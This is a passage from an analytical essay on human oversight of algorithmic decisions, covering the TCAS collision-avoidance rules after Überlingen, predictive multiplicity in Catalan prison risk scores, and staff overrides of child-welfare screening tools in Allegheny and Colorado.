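TCAS has the narrow task of keeping aircraft apart by changing their altitude, and everyone agrees on that aim. Engineers can test it against recorded or simulated encounters. Testing did not prevent the failure to reverse the Boeing's instruction, but EUROCONTROL could replay the collision with the modified software to see whether the change would have helped. A mistaken instruction also usually does little harm. TCAS often tells pilots to level off when they were about to do so anyway, so obeying only means ending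 the climb or descent a little early.

The strongest argument for giving TCAS priority is coordination. A pilot who overrides it may judge the situation correctly from one cockpit but still steer into the path of another aircraft whose crew is following its own instruction. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) recorded 1,084 European encounters, and both aircraft received instructions in only 172 of them. But pilots can't reliably tell whether the other crew has received an instruction, so they need to follow the same rule every time.

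A rule that always favoured the controller would also remove the conflict between instructions, but it would fail when a controller overlooked the danger, lost radio contact or confused two aircraft, which are the failures TCAS is meant to catch.

Most government decisions lack at least three of these conditions. Hurricane specialists have three hours to prepare a forecast, and American intelligence agencies argued about Iraq's aluminium tubes for more than a year. Officials who decide on welfare or criminal justice pursue several aims and may never learn whether a decision was right. Two caseworkers who decide differently about similar families may be treating them unfairly, but neither decision makes the other dangerous.

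A government could easily meet the remaining condition by imposing one rule on everyone, such as a rule fixed in advance for choosing among models. But a rule that requires staff to accept every output can repeat one model's error across thousands of cases. With TCAS, that risk is worth taking because a single pilot who doesn't follow the rule can cause a fatal collision. An agency that wants to make an algorithm's output binding would need a comparable reason, beyond greater accuracy on average.

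### How often pilots comply

Pilots follow TCAS less reliably than the rule requires. Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL measured compliance in two ways, using 12 months of radar data from the busiest European airspace. They examined 1,176 initial advisories that each lasted at least eight seconds.

The first method checked whether an aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds, and only 37.9 per cent had. This test is harsh, because a pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute. The second method allowed for reaction time and acceleration. It counted 55.0 per cent as following the instruction and another 31.4 per cent as moving in the right direction but too weakly.

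The choice of method matters even more for pilots who appeared to do the opposite of what TCAS instructed. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), cited the study's first edition, which put their share at 34 per cent. The second method puts it at about 1 per cent. Michalski and Drozdowski think the first method may overcount such cases because many pilots were only slow to stop a fast climb or descent, so the study doesn't show that a third of pilots defy TCAS. Compliance with instructions to climb or descend, the kind issued at Überlingen, was still poor. The share of pilots who followed them correctly never exceeded 33 per cent under either method.

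The radar data did not show why pilots departed from the instructions. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, respondents had not followed 15 per cent of advisories. The main reason, given in 45 per cent of these cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. The Überlingen recordings show the danger of relying on sight. Fifty-six seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's pilot said he could see the other aircraft, and the navigator later said it would pass beneath them.

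Some crews can't receive instructions from TCAS. In a 14-day sample of airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that TCAS was set to give only traffic advisories on 0.6 per cent of flights and was not operating on another 1.4 per cent. They attribute most of the incorrect settings to crew error.

The rules therefore give TCAS final authority, but in practice pilots still decide whether to follow it. These figures suggest that pilots don't accept its instructions readily enough, which is the opposite of automation bias. Simulator training can help, and so can airlines by checking flight data and telling crews how they responded. Neither measure requires changing who has the final say.

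### Who answered for the collision

German law bars accident investigators from assigning blame, so the BFU identified only causes. It named two immediate causes, the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction. It also attributed the accident to the contradictory rules and to Skyguide's management, which had not ensured continuous staffing at night.

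Some of the countries involved disagreed, and their statements appear in the report's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow TCAS because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above. But the TCAS data show that the aircraft was still at about 36,000 feet when it received the first instruction to climb. Russia's complaint that the controller had reported the Boeing on the wrong side was better founded. Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, wanted more emphasis on management failures and said the system had not given the people involved the support and training they needed.

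Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The controller never stood trial. A man whose wife and two children died in the collision killed him in February 2004. In September 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent manslaughter and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine.

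Bashkirian Airlines also sued Germany. In July 2006, a court in Konstanz held the German state liable for the airline's losses. It found Germany responsible for mistakes made in Skyguide's Swiss control room because Germany had not lawfully transferred control of its airspace to the company. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled in 2013 without a final ruling.

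## Prison risk scores: choosing among equally accurate models

Prisons in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to rate inmates' risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Social workers, psychologists and lawyers on the prison staff use the rating in their own evaluations, which judges consider when they decide on parole. A prison service could build many models that predict reoffending about equally well but rate some prisoners differently, so whoever picks the model helps decide those prisoners' ratings.

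### What counts as equally accurate

To define predictive multiplicity precisely, researchers choose a reference model and a tolerance, written ε. Another model is comparable if:

its error rate ≤ the reference model's error rate + ε

If the reference model misclassifies 35 per cent of people and ε is one percentage point, any model that misclassifies 36 per cent or fewer is comparable. All the comparable models of a given type form the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. Predictive multiplicity exists when at least two models in the set give different predictions for the same person.

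Researchers have to choose ε themselves, because the mathematics does not determine the right value. A larger ε can only add models to the set, so it can increase the number of people the models disagree about but never reduce it. Researchers also differ in how they choose the reference model. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* allows any model that performs satisfactorily, while other researchers start from the most accurate model they can find.

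Researchers can measure how much the models disagree about one person by counting the pairs of models that disagree. If 60 of 78 models rate a prisoner low risk and 18 rate him high, 60 × 18 = 1,080 of the 3,003 possible pairs disagree. Two models picked at random would agree about him 64 per cent of the time.

### The Catalan study

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured this disagreement using records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. They counted people as reoffenders if, within five years of release, they committed a crime that sent them back to prison. Returning to prison for an older crime did not count. They used a program to label the records and revised it until it matched the answers of researchers at the Catalan justice department, who checked samples of the labels.

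Singh and Castillo's models are points systems, which add up whole-number points for factors such as education, drug dependence and age at first offence. They label a person a likely reoffender if the total reaches a threshold. Singh and Castillo designed the models so that progress on any factor could never raise a prisoner's score. They built a model from each of ten random starting points, then searched for others whose error was at most one percentage point higher and whose error rates differed little by age, sex and nationality. This gave them 78 models.

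Singh and Castillo tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 per cent reoffended, compared with about 55 per cent in the data used to build the models. Five years had not yet passed for people released between 2015 and 2018, so they could include those who had already reoffended but could not yet count the rest as non-reoffenders.

### How much the models agreed

For many models, as for two, the number of errors limits the amount of disagreement. Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the people. Singh and Castillo use this to prove a minimum for the average agreement between pairs of models:

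average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(*K* − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [*K*(*K* − 1)/2]

Here *K* is the number of models, μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. The ten starting models were wrong about 35.4 per cent of the test group on average. If that rate holds for all 78 models, μ is 27.6 and the minimum is about 54 per cent.

The actual figure was 91 per cent, or 37 percentage points higher. All 78 models gave the same label to nearly 70 per cent of people. The models gave very different numbers of points to the same factors, but they mostly made the same mistakes, and they disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

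Earlier studies, including some that used data from the American risk tool COMPAS, often found much more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, on progress and on equal error rates, may have ruled out many of the models that would have disagreed. Their result also covers only the models their search found. A comparable model outside the 78 might reverse a label on which all 78 agree.

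### The lowest-risk rule and its cost

For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns. This labels a prisoner a likely reoffender only if every model does. They base the proposal on the legal principle of *favor rei*, which resolves doubt in favour of the accused. Spanish prison law calls for a "probability judgment" before release, so they argue that some doubt is built into the assessment. Prisoners also usually can't see the scoring rule, which makes it hard for them to challenge a score.

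The table applies the error rates from the test to 1,000 released prisoners, 290 of whom reoffend.

| | Reoffenders labelled low risk | Non-reoffenders labelled likely to reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 244 | 37 |
| One points model (average of the ten starting models) | 49 | 305 |
| Lowest-risk rule | 90 | 197 |

Compared with one points model, the lenient rule misses 41 more reoffenders and wrongly labels 108 fewer people. Whether that is better depends on whether missing one reoffender is worse than wrongly labelling two or three people. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the harm to public safety but stress that the rule misses far fewer reoffenders than RisCanvi. That comparison understates the harm, because the improvement over RisCanvi comes from the new models, and the rule reverses part of it.

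The rule also classified more people correctly than the single model did, 71 per cent against 65. Singh and Castillo say this is because most prisoners do not reoffend, so moving doubtful cases to low risk is usually correct, and because the models had learned from data with too many reoffenders. A prison service might therefore get much of the benefit by raising one model's threshold for high risk. Singh and Castillo compared their rule with averaging, random choice and a highest-risk rule, but not with this simpler change.

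All 78 models predicted that the 197 people wrongly labelled under the rule would reoffend, but none of these people did. Averaging the models or referring disputed cases to staff would not help them, because all the models gave the same prediction.

### Four ways to settle a disagreement

| Rule | What a disputed prisoner receives | Who or what settles the score |
|---|---|---|
| Average the models | A score between the highest and the lowest | Whoever chose the models and their weights |
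| Take the most lenient | The lowest score | Whoever chose the models and the tolerance |
| Refer the case to a person | A staff member's judgement | That person, if the case is disputed enough to reach them |
| Repair the models | A corrected score | Records of who reoffended, with another rule for cases still in dispute |

Averaging the scores of several models reduces the effect of chance in how any one of them was built. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* tested this on 1,500 medical imaging models, trained in groups of 50 whose members differed only in some of their random starting values. Models in the same group gave conflicting diagnoses on 1.2 to 50 per cent of images, depending on the group. Combining the models and leaving low-agreement cases to experts made the remaining diagnoses more accurate and more stable.

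In Catalonia, averaging scored lower than the lowest-risk rule on balanced accuracy, which weights accuracy on reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally. Singh and Castillo also object that combined models are harder to explain. This objection is weaker for points systems, because averaging their points produces another points system, though a longer one with fractional points.

The most lenient rule is simple and always gives two prisoners with the same record the same score. But each model added to the pool can only lower a prisoner's score or leave it unchanged, so an official who widens the tolerance also makes the rule more lenient. A low score can also disadvantage a prisoner, because RisCanvi informs rehabilitation programmes, which are meant to match the intensity of help to the level of risk. Singh and Castillo limit their argument to punitive decisions.

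Referral takes the most staff time. At least one of the 78 models differed from the majority in about 30 per cent of cases, so a prison service might refer only cases with a larger minority. Catalan staff already evaluate prisoners themselves, so referral would mean evaluating some of them more closely. Its value would depend on how staff respond to conflicting scores. Singh and Castillo cite research that found both experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. They also cite press reports that staff lowered some high RisCanvi scores and gave reasons, but prosecutors still used the original scores to oppose release, so a staff member's decision may not be final in practice.

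### Repairing the models with outcomes

The first three rules accept the models as they are. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, instead use a disagreement to find out which model is wrong and correct it. Their method is for models that predict probabilities, and it works as follows:

1. Find everyone for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than a chosen amount, such as five percentage points.
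2. Divide these people into two groups, according to which model predicts the higher risk.
3. Compare each model's average prediction for each group with the share who actually reoffended.
4. Take the largest mismatch, allowing for the size of the group, and shift that model's predictions for the whole group by the size of the error.
5. Repeat until the models differ on only a small share of people.

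Suppose the first model predicts a 60 per cent risk for everyone in a group and the second predicts 30 per cent. In the records, 35 per cent of them reoffended. The first prediction is 25 points too high and the second is five points too low, so the method lowers the first model's prediction for the group to 35 per cent.

The improvement shows up in the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a person who reoffended and 0 for one who did not. For the first model it was:

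0.35 × (1 − 0.60)² + 0.65 × (0 − 0.60)² = 0.29

After the shift it is:

0.35 × (1 − 0.35)² + 0.65 × (0 − 0.35)² = 0.2275

The group's error has fallen by 0.0625, the square of the 25-point shift. If the group makes up a fifth of prisoners, the model's overall error falls by a fifth of that, or 0.0125. The models are now only five points apart on this group.

The process has to end because each shift reduces one model's squared error by at least a fixed amount, and squared error can't fall below zero. The reduction has a minimum size because, as long as the models differ on a sizeable share of people, at least one of them must be wrong by a sizeable amount. If their average predictions for a group are more than five points apart, for example, they can't both be within two and a half points of the actual rate.

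All of this requires data on outcomes. If two models predict rates of 60 and 30 per cent for the same people, at least one is wrong, but we need the actual rate of 35 per cent to tell which is further off. The outcome records should not have been used to build either model, because a model can fit the data it was built on and still predict badly for other people. Roth and colleagues estimate that halving the share of people left in dispute takes roughly eight times as much data. In Catalonia, outcomes are complete only five years after release, so a repair made today would rely on data about people released in 2021 or earlier.

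The method guarantees that the models will end up agreeing, but they may still be wrong. In the example from Marx and colleagues described earlier, the correct answer is yes when exactly one of two features is present. One straight-line model says yes if either feature is present, and another says yes unless both are. Repairing this pair makes both models perfect. But if the first is paired with a model that says yes only when feature A is present without feature B, both end up predicting 50 per cent for half the cases, and the method stops because they now agree.

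Even after repair, a small difference between the models' estimates can lead to opposite decisions if the cut-off falls between them. In the worked example, the models finish at 35 and 30 per cent, so a cut-off of 33 per cent would still separate them. Roth and colleagues suggest sending the few remaining disputed cases to an expert panel or giving those people the benefit of the doubt.

*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) notes that Roth and colleagues did not test the method on real models. Officials with many models also need to choose which to reconcile first, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) starts with the pairs that disagree most. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) studied a related technique, recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed rates. Across nine credit datasets, recalibration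 reduced disagreement when the models' probabilities were badly off, but when the probabilities were already accurate and the sample was small, it could make the models less accurate and more likely to disagree.

Roth and colleagues also describe a "contestable" model, which anyone can challenge by naming a group for which its predictions are wrong on average. The model is corrected if the group is large enough and the records support the challenge. A prisoners' organisation could use this procedure without building its own model, but a single prisoner could not, because one outcome is almost no evidence of whether a probability was right.

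### Is an arbitrary score unfair?

A prisoner rated high risk by one model and low risk by another that is just as accurate might call his rating arbitrary. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong anyone. They discuss mainly employers and lenders. Software follows a rule, so a rejected loan applicant can't complain that there was none. They conclude that the most plausible complaint is that the lender could have used a method that served its own goals better. But a lender has no duty to applicants to pursue its profits efficiently. Rejecting good borrowers by mistake is unfortunate for them, but it doesn't wrong them unless something else is involved, such as racial discrimination or a broken promise.

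Creel and Hellman answer the objection that like cases should be treated alike. They argue that two applicants are alike only in relation to some purpose, such as repaying a loan. A tool that treats equally good borrowers differently is therefore just serving its purpose imperfectly, and they have already rejected that complaint.

They do see a wrong when many firms use the same tool, or tools built on the same data, because this may shut the same people out of a whole sector. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using one algorithm everywhere makes such exclusion more likely, and concludes that the objections to the practice are not generally decisive.

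Creel and Hellman's defence of isolated arbitrary decisions does not cover prisons, because they make an exception for criminal justice, where so much is at stake for the individual that the state has a duty to be accurate. Advice to avoid a monopoly also helps little where the state is deliberately the only decision-maker, as *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* notes about immigration.

The duty of accuracy does not settle the matter either, because the comparable models are about equally accurate. The prisoner's better argument is that the state should give a reason for a decision affecting his liberty, and a developer's chance choice of model has nothing to do with him. The disagreement between models gives him a claim to a procedure that officials can justify, such as a published rule that doubt counts in the prisoner's favour, or a review by someone who has to give reasons. It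 does not show that the higher rating is wrong or that he should be released.

### The proposal to disclose conflicting predictions

Officials can apply such a procedure only if they know that the models conflict. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose that the companies and agencies that supply high-risk AI systems tell users about conflicting predictions. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk and requires them to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act's rules on documentation and instructions call for information about accuracy for specific people as well as overall. They reason that if comparable models conflict over someone, none of them can reliably predict that person's outcome.

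A supplier would retrain its model several times with different random starting values, settings or samples of the data, and keep the versions that performed about equally well. It would then calculate a conflict ratio for each person, which measures how much these versions disagree about that person. The prison service could use the ratio to decide which scores to rely on and which to examine more closely, in addition to the human oversight the Act requires.

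This is fairly easy to do, since it works with any type of model and needs no new outcome data. But the supplier decides how widely to search and which versions count as comparable, and a narrow search would find fewer conflicts. A conflict ratio of zero can also give false reassurance, because models can agree and still be wrong. The Catalan models all agreed on the wrong label for more than a quarter of the people who did not reoffend.

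No court has tested Frohnapfel and colleagues' reading of the Act, and European standards bodies were still working out how to measure accuracy when the researchers wrote their paper. The researchers expected the duties for many high-risk systems to begin in August 2026, but a later law postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The researchers' proposal would give the information to the organisation that uses the system, so a prisoner would learn of the conflict only if the prison service passed it on.

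## Child-protection calls: staff who may overrule a risk score

When someone reports possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. They may overrule it, though for the highest-risk cases the county has required a supervisor's approval. Soon after the tool was introduced, a software fault made it show some wrong scores, and researchers could later check whether staff had followed them.

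### What the screener sees

The tool draws on county records about everyone named in a report, including their past contact with child welfare, public benefits, the courts and mental health services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes its first version, which contained two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed only the highest score across both models and all children in the report. If two siblings scored 9 and 12 for foster care and 16 and 7 for another report, the screener saw 16.

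The screener saw no explanation of the score but could look up the underlying records and knew what the caller had said. If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved, and they could investigate a family with a low score without that approval.

Reports of physical or sexual abuse must lead to an investigation, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The tool therefore matters mainly for reports of neglect, such as poor housing or hygiene. Without it, staff might use a manual risk assessment rather than judgement alone. About two-thirds of American states use some version of one called Structured Decision Making, according to another paper by the department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

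The county introduced a second version in December 2018, and in October 2026 its website still described the tool as in use. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* presents the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Earlier county material, such as a summary by Allegheny County DHS (2019), described it as predicting foster care. Harm and foster care entry are different outcomes, because entry depends partly on the agency's own decisions. The website does not give the current threshold for a default investigation or identify who must approve an override, so the rule about scores of 18 and above is certain only for 2016 and 2017.

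### Did staff follow the wrong scores?

In Allegheny, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool calculated scores as though parts of a family's record didn't exist. If staff were prone to automation bias, this fault could have led them to miss a danger when the displayed score was too low, or to act on a false alarm when it was too high. Other scores differed because the records changed later, for instance when staff identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right.

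De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score staff saw and the decision they made. The data covered January 2015 to December 2017. The researchers excluded reports that the law required staff to investigate and reports about families with open cases, which left 11,802 reports.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Should have had the mandatory label, before the tool existed | 58% |
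| Should have had the mandatory label, after its introduction | 71% |
| Displayed with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Displayed with the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, other reports | About 30% |

Staff investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the county introduced the tool, but their choices matched the scores more closely afterwards. They still often investigated when the displayed score was too low. Many of these decisions seem to have been sound, because investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the second-last row of the table, compared with 15 per cent of those in the last row.

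Staff were less successful at overruling false alarms. When a score was too high, they investigated less often only if it was in the top range, and they still investigated 57 per cent of the reports that carried the mandatory label by mistake. Some of those families would have been investigated even without the label. But the approval rule made it harder to dismiss a false alarm than to investigate a family with a low score, which may partly explain the difference.

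De-Arteaga and colleagues treat a score as correct if the tool would have displayed it without the fault, so the study measures whether staff resisted a computer error, not whether they judged a child's actual risk better than a working tool would have. It also doesn't prove that staff noticed the errors, because they could see records that the tool had missed and may have reached the same decisions without considering the score.

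Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. This suggests the score had little influence on these cases, which makes it hard to explain why the share investigated rose by 13 percentage points when the tool was introduced. Perhaps using the tool changed how staff read family records in general.

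The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would do as well. The tool is now ten years old, so many current screeners have probably never worked without it, and the 2020 study can't show how they would respond to a similar fault.

### Overrides and racial disparities

A team at Carnegie Mellon University and two other universities then studied whether overrides widened or narrowed the gap between Black and white children. The county supplied corrected data after the team published its results in 2022, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with that data. These are the corrected shares of children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated if it had followed the tool.

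| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff overrides therefore removed most of the extra disparity that the tool would have produced by itself. But the gap was almost the same before the tool arrived, so these figures don't show that staff and the tool together made screening much fairer. The tool-only row also assumes that the county would investigate every child rated high-risk. That is 58 per cent of all the children, which is more than staff did investigate, and investigating fewer might have produced a smaller gap.

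The corrected data also changed whether staff appeared more accurate than the tool. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff using it for 46.5 per cent. In the new analysis, staff were right for 50.4 per cent and the tool for 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think either can claim to be more accurate. They also object to the comparison itself, because it scores staff on the outcomes the tool predicts, while staff are deciding something else, such as whether a family needs a visit now.

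Overrides have made disparities worse elsewhere. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes research by the economist Alex Albright on Kentucky, where a reform set default bail decisions according to a risk score. Judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Both the child-protection staff and the judges had discretion, so discretion alone cannot explain why the staff narrowed a disparity and the judges widened one.

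### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies do not show whether children were safer. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this in a large Colorado county with a similar tool that some of the same researchers had developed. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly chose which families' scores staff could see. The sample contained 4,681 children.

Teams of usually four to six people made the decisions. They heard the allegation, checked the score if it was available and talked until they agreed. The tool used family history but nothing from the new allegation. No score required an investigation. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

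Grimon and Mills measured harm through hospital records, which the teams did not see. When the score was available, children later had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 5 per cent of the time for the index and about 7 per cent for injuries. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the index. The results are encouraging, but a second trial of similar size could easily find a smaller effect.

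Teams with the tool investigated about 30 per cent of families, no more than teams without it, and they investigated no more of the families with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without the tool. Notes from the teams' discussions also contained more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed.

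The trial also bears on Allegheny's default for high scores. Among Colorado children who scored 20 but were not investigated, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above when it could. Staff who saw the score therefore seem to have had good reasons for not investigating these children, and a rule forcing them to investigate would have gained little. But the group was small, and the difference could be due to chance.

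The results on race are also uncertain. Without the tool, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With it, the two groups were investigated at about the same rate. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had little more than 20 children.

No group in the trial followed the tool automatically, because state law requires investigations in some cases where the score is low. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated what would happen if the tool alone decided, using assumptions that favoured the tool. They estimated that staff with the tool did at least about as well at preventing harm, and that relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children. Because this comparison was simulated, the trial is good evidence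 that a score can help staff, but weaker evidence that staff should have the final say. Grimon and Mills mention one other randomised trial, of a similar tool at a different agency, but it could not detect effects on children because of disruption from Covid-19 and the way it assigned families.

### Do officials follow advice that fits a stereotype?

Staff who don't follow every recommendation may still choose unfairly which ones to follow. Selective adherence means accepting advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this and for automation bias in three experiments with 605 to 1,345 participants each.

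The participants in the first two experiments were ordinary citizens. They received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

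The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it also found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal. The evidence of selective adherence therefore comes from citizens and does not show that officials behave the same way.

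Officials may also favour advice that confirms their own opinion. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers who respond this way could catch some of a system's mistakes but would rarely use it to correct their own. A supervisor who saw them usually agree with the system might wrongly conclude that two independent judgements supported each decision.

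### The admissions experiment

Lee and colleagues tested whether the choice between two models of about equal accuracy changes experienced reviewers' decisions at a highly selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Staff saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the university's past admissions. The researchers trained one model on a single earlier year and the other on two, and randomly chose which model's score to display for each of 19,545 applicants. Reviewers did not know which model had produced the score.

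The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73 per cent, an example of the predictive multiplicity found in the Catalan prison scores. Among these applicants, the university admitted about 4.0 per cent of those whose lower score was displayed and 4.4 per cent of those whose higher score was displayed. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance, and it did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened.

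Lee and colleagues conclude that reviewers' decisions depended little on which score they saw. But their data are also consistent with an effect of up to about one percentage point. When only 4 per cent of applicants get in, an increase of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. In about 45 per cent of the disputed cases, the scores also differed by only one point, which a sensible reviewer might ignore.

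The experiment can't show how much weight reviewers gave the scores. Reviewers may have ignored them, or used them but discounted small differences. Lee and colleagues call the scores consequential because applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in. But the models were built to predict admission, so that pattern would appear even if no reviewer had looked at the scores.

Lee and colleagues list other limits. The models differed partly because one used older data, so the results may not apply to models that differ for other reasons. Most disagreements involved applicants in the middle of the scale, who had little chance of admission, although the researchers also found no clear effect among high scorers. The university also set no threshold and told staff to treat the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention.

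That last condition makes the experiment a poor guide to any government office that attaches a default to a score. An Allegheny screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a report if the foster-care score was 18 instead of 17, but no such rule applied to an admissions officer who saw a 9 instead of an 8. The stakes also differ, since a screener who dismisses a high score may later have to account for a child's injury. The experiment does show that arbitrary differences between models need not have a large effect on decisions when experienced staff have other evidence and may freely disagree. Lee and colleagues do not present this as a general defence of human oversight, which the researcher Ben Green has criticised for lending legitimacy to flawed systems.

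### When overruling a score helps

Suppose a tool flags 100 families for investigation and is wrong about 20 of them. If staff reject 20 flags at random, they will cancel, on average, four needless investigations and 16 necessary ones. Overruling the tool reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than half of the flags staff reject are wrong.

The standard is higher if one mistake is worse than the other:

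share of rejected flags that must be wrong = harm of missing a child / (harm of missing a child + harm of a needless investigation)

If missing a child in danger is four times as bad as a needless investigation, staff overrides do more good than harm only when more than 80 per cent of the flags they reject are wrong. An override rate therefore means little on its own. In 2016 and 2017, Allegheny staff declined to investigate about a third of the reports displayed with the mandatory label, which could have been a very good or very bad result depending on how many of those reports involved a child in danger.

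Staff are most likely to choose well when they have information the tool lacks. In Colorado they had the new allegation, and in Allegheny they had records that the tool was missing because of the fault. Someone who merely distrusts a score has no such information and may be acting on a stereotype. An agency could ask staff to write down the fact that led them to depart from the score, which would help a supervisor tell whether they had new information or only distrusted the score.

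Staff need time to find a reason to overrule a score. Erin Dalton, the director of Allegheny's human services department, has said that workers shouldn't have to make 14,000 to 16,000 screening decisions a year on very imperfect information, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's summary of Associated Press reporting. She was arguing for the tool, but the workload is also a reason to worry that staff won't overrule it when they should. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too heavily on automated advice. In Colorado, the score's benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. The long discussions may only have been a sign that the cases were difficult, but screeners who have to rush can't have them.

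Feedback is harder to provide because staff can learn what an investigator found only if they investigate the family. If they don't, they may hear nothing unless someone reports the family again. In their evaluation of the Allegheny tool for the county, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. That is a weak test, since a child can suffer harm without anyone reporting it. In the Colorado trial, for example, hospital visits for injuries fell by a fifth, while the number of new reports barely changed. An agency could link its overrides to hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did for their trial, and tell staff how often those decisions had turned out well. Hurricane forecasters receive similar checks after every season.

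Allegheny's rule required staff to get approval only when they wanted to close a high-scoring report, which made it harder to disagree with high scores than with low ones. Such a rule makes sense if the county considers overlooking a child in danger much worse than investigating a family needlessly, but it encourages staff to accept false alarms, and families bear the consequences. The Colorado evidence suggests that an agency can do without the rule when a team discusses every case. Where one screener decides alone, a second opinion on high scores may be worth keeping, if supervisors also sometimes review decisions to investigate families with low scores.

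### Who answers to the family

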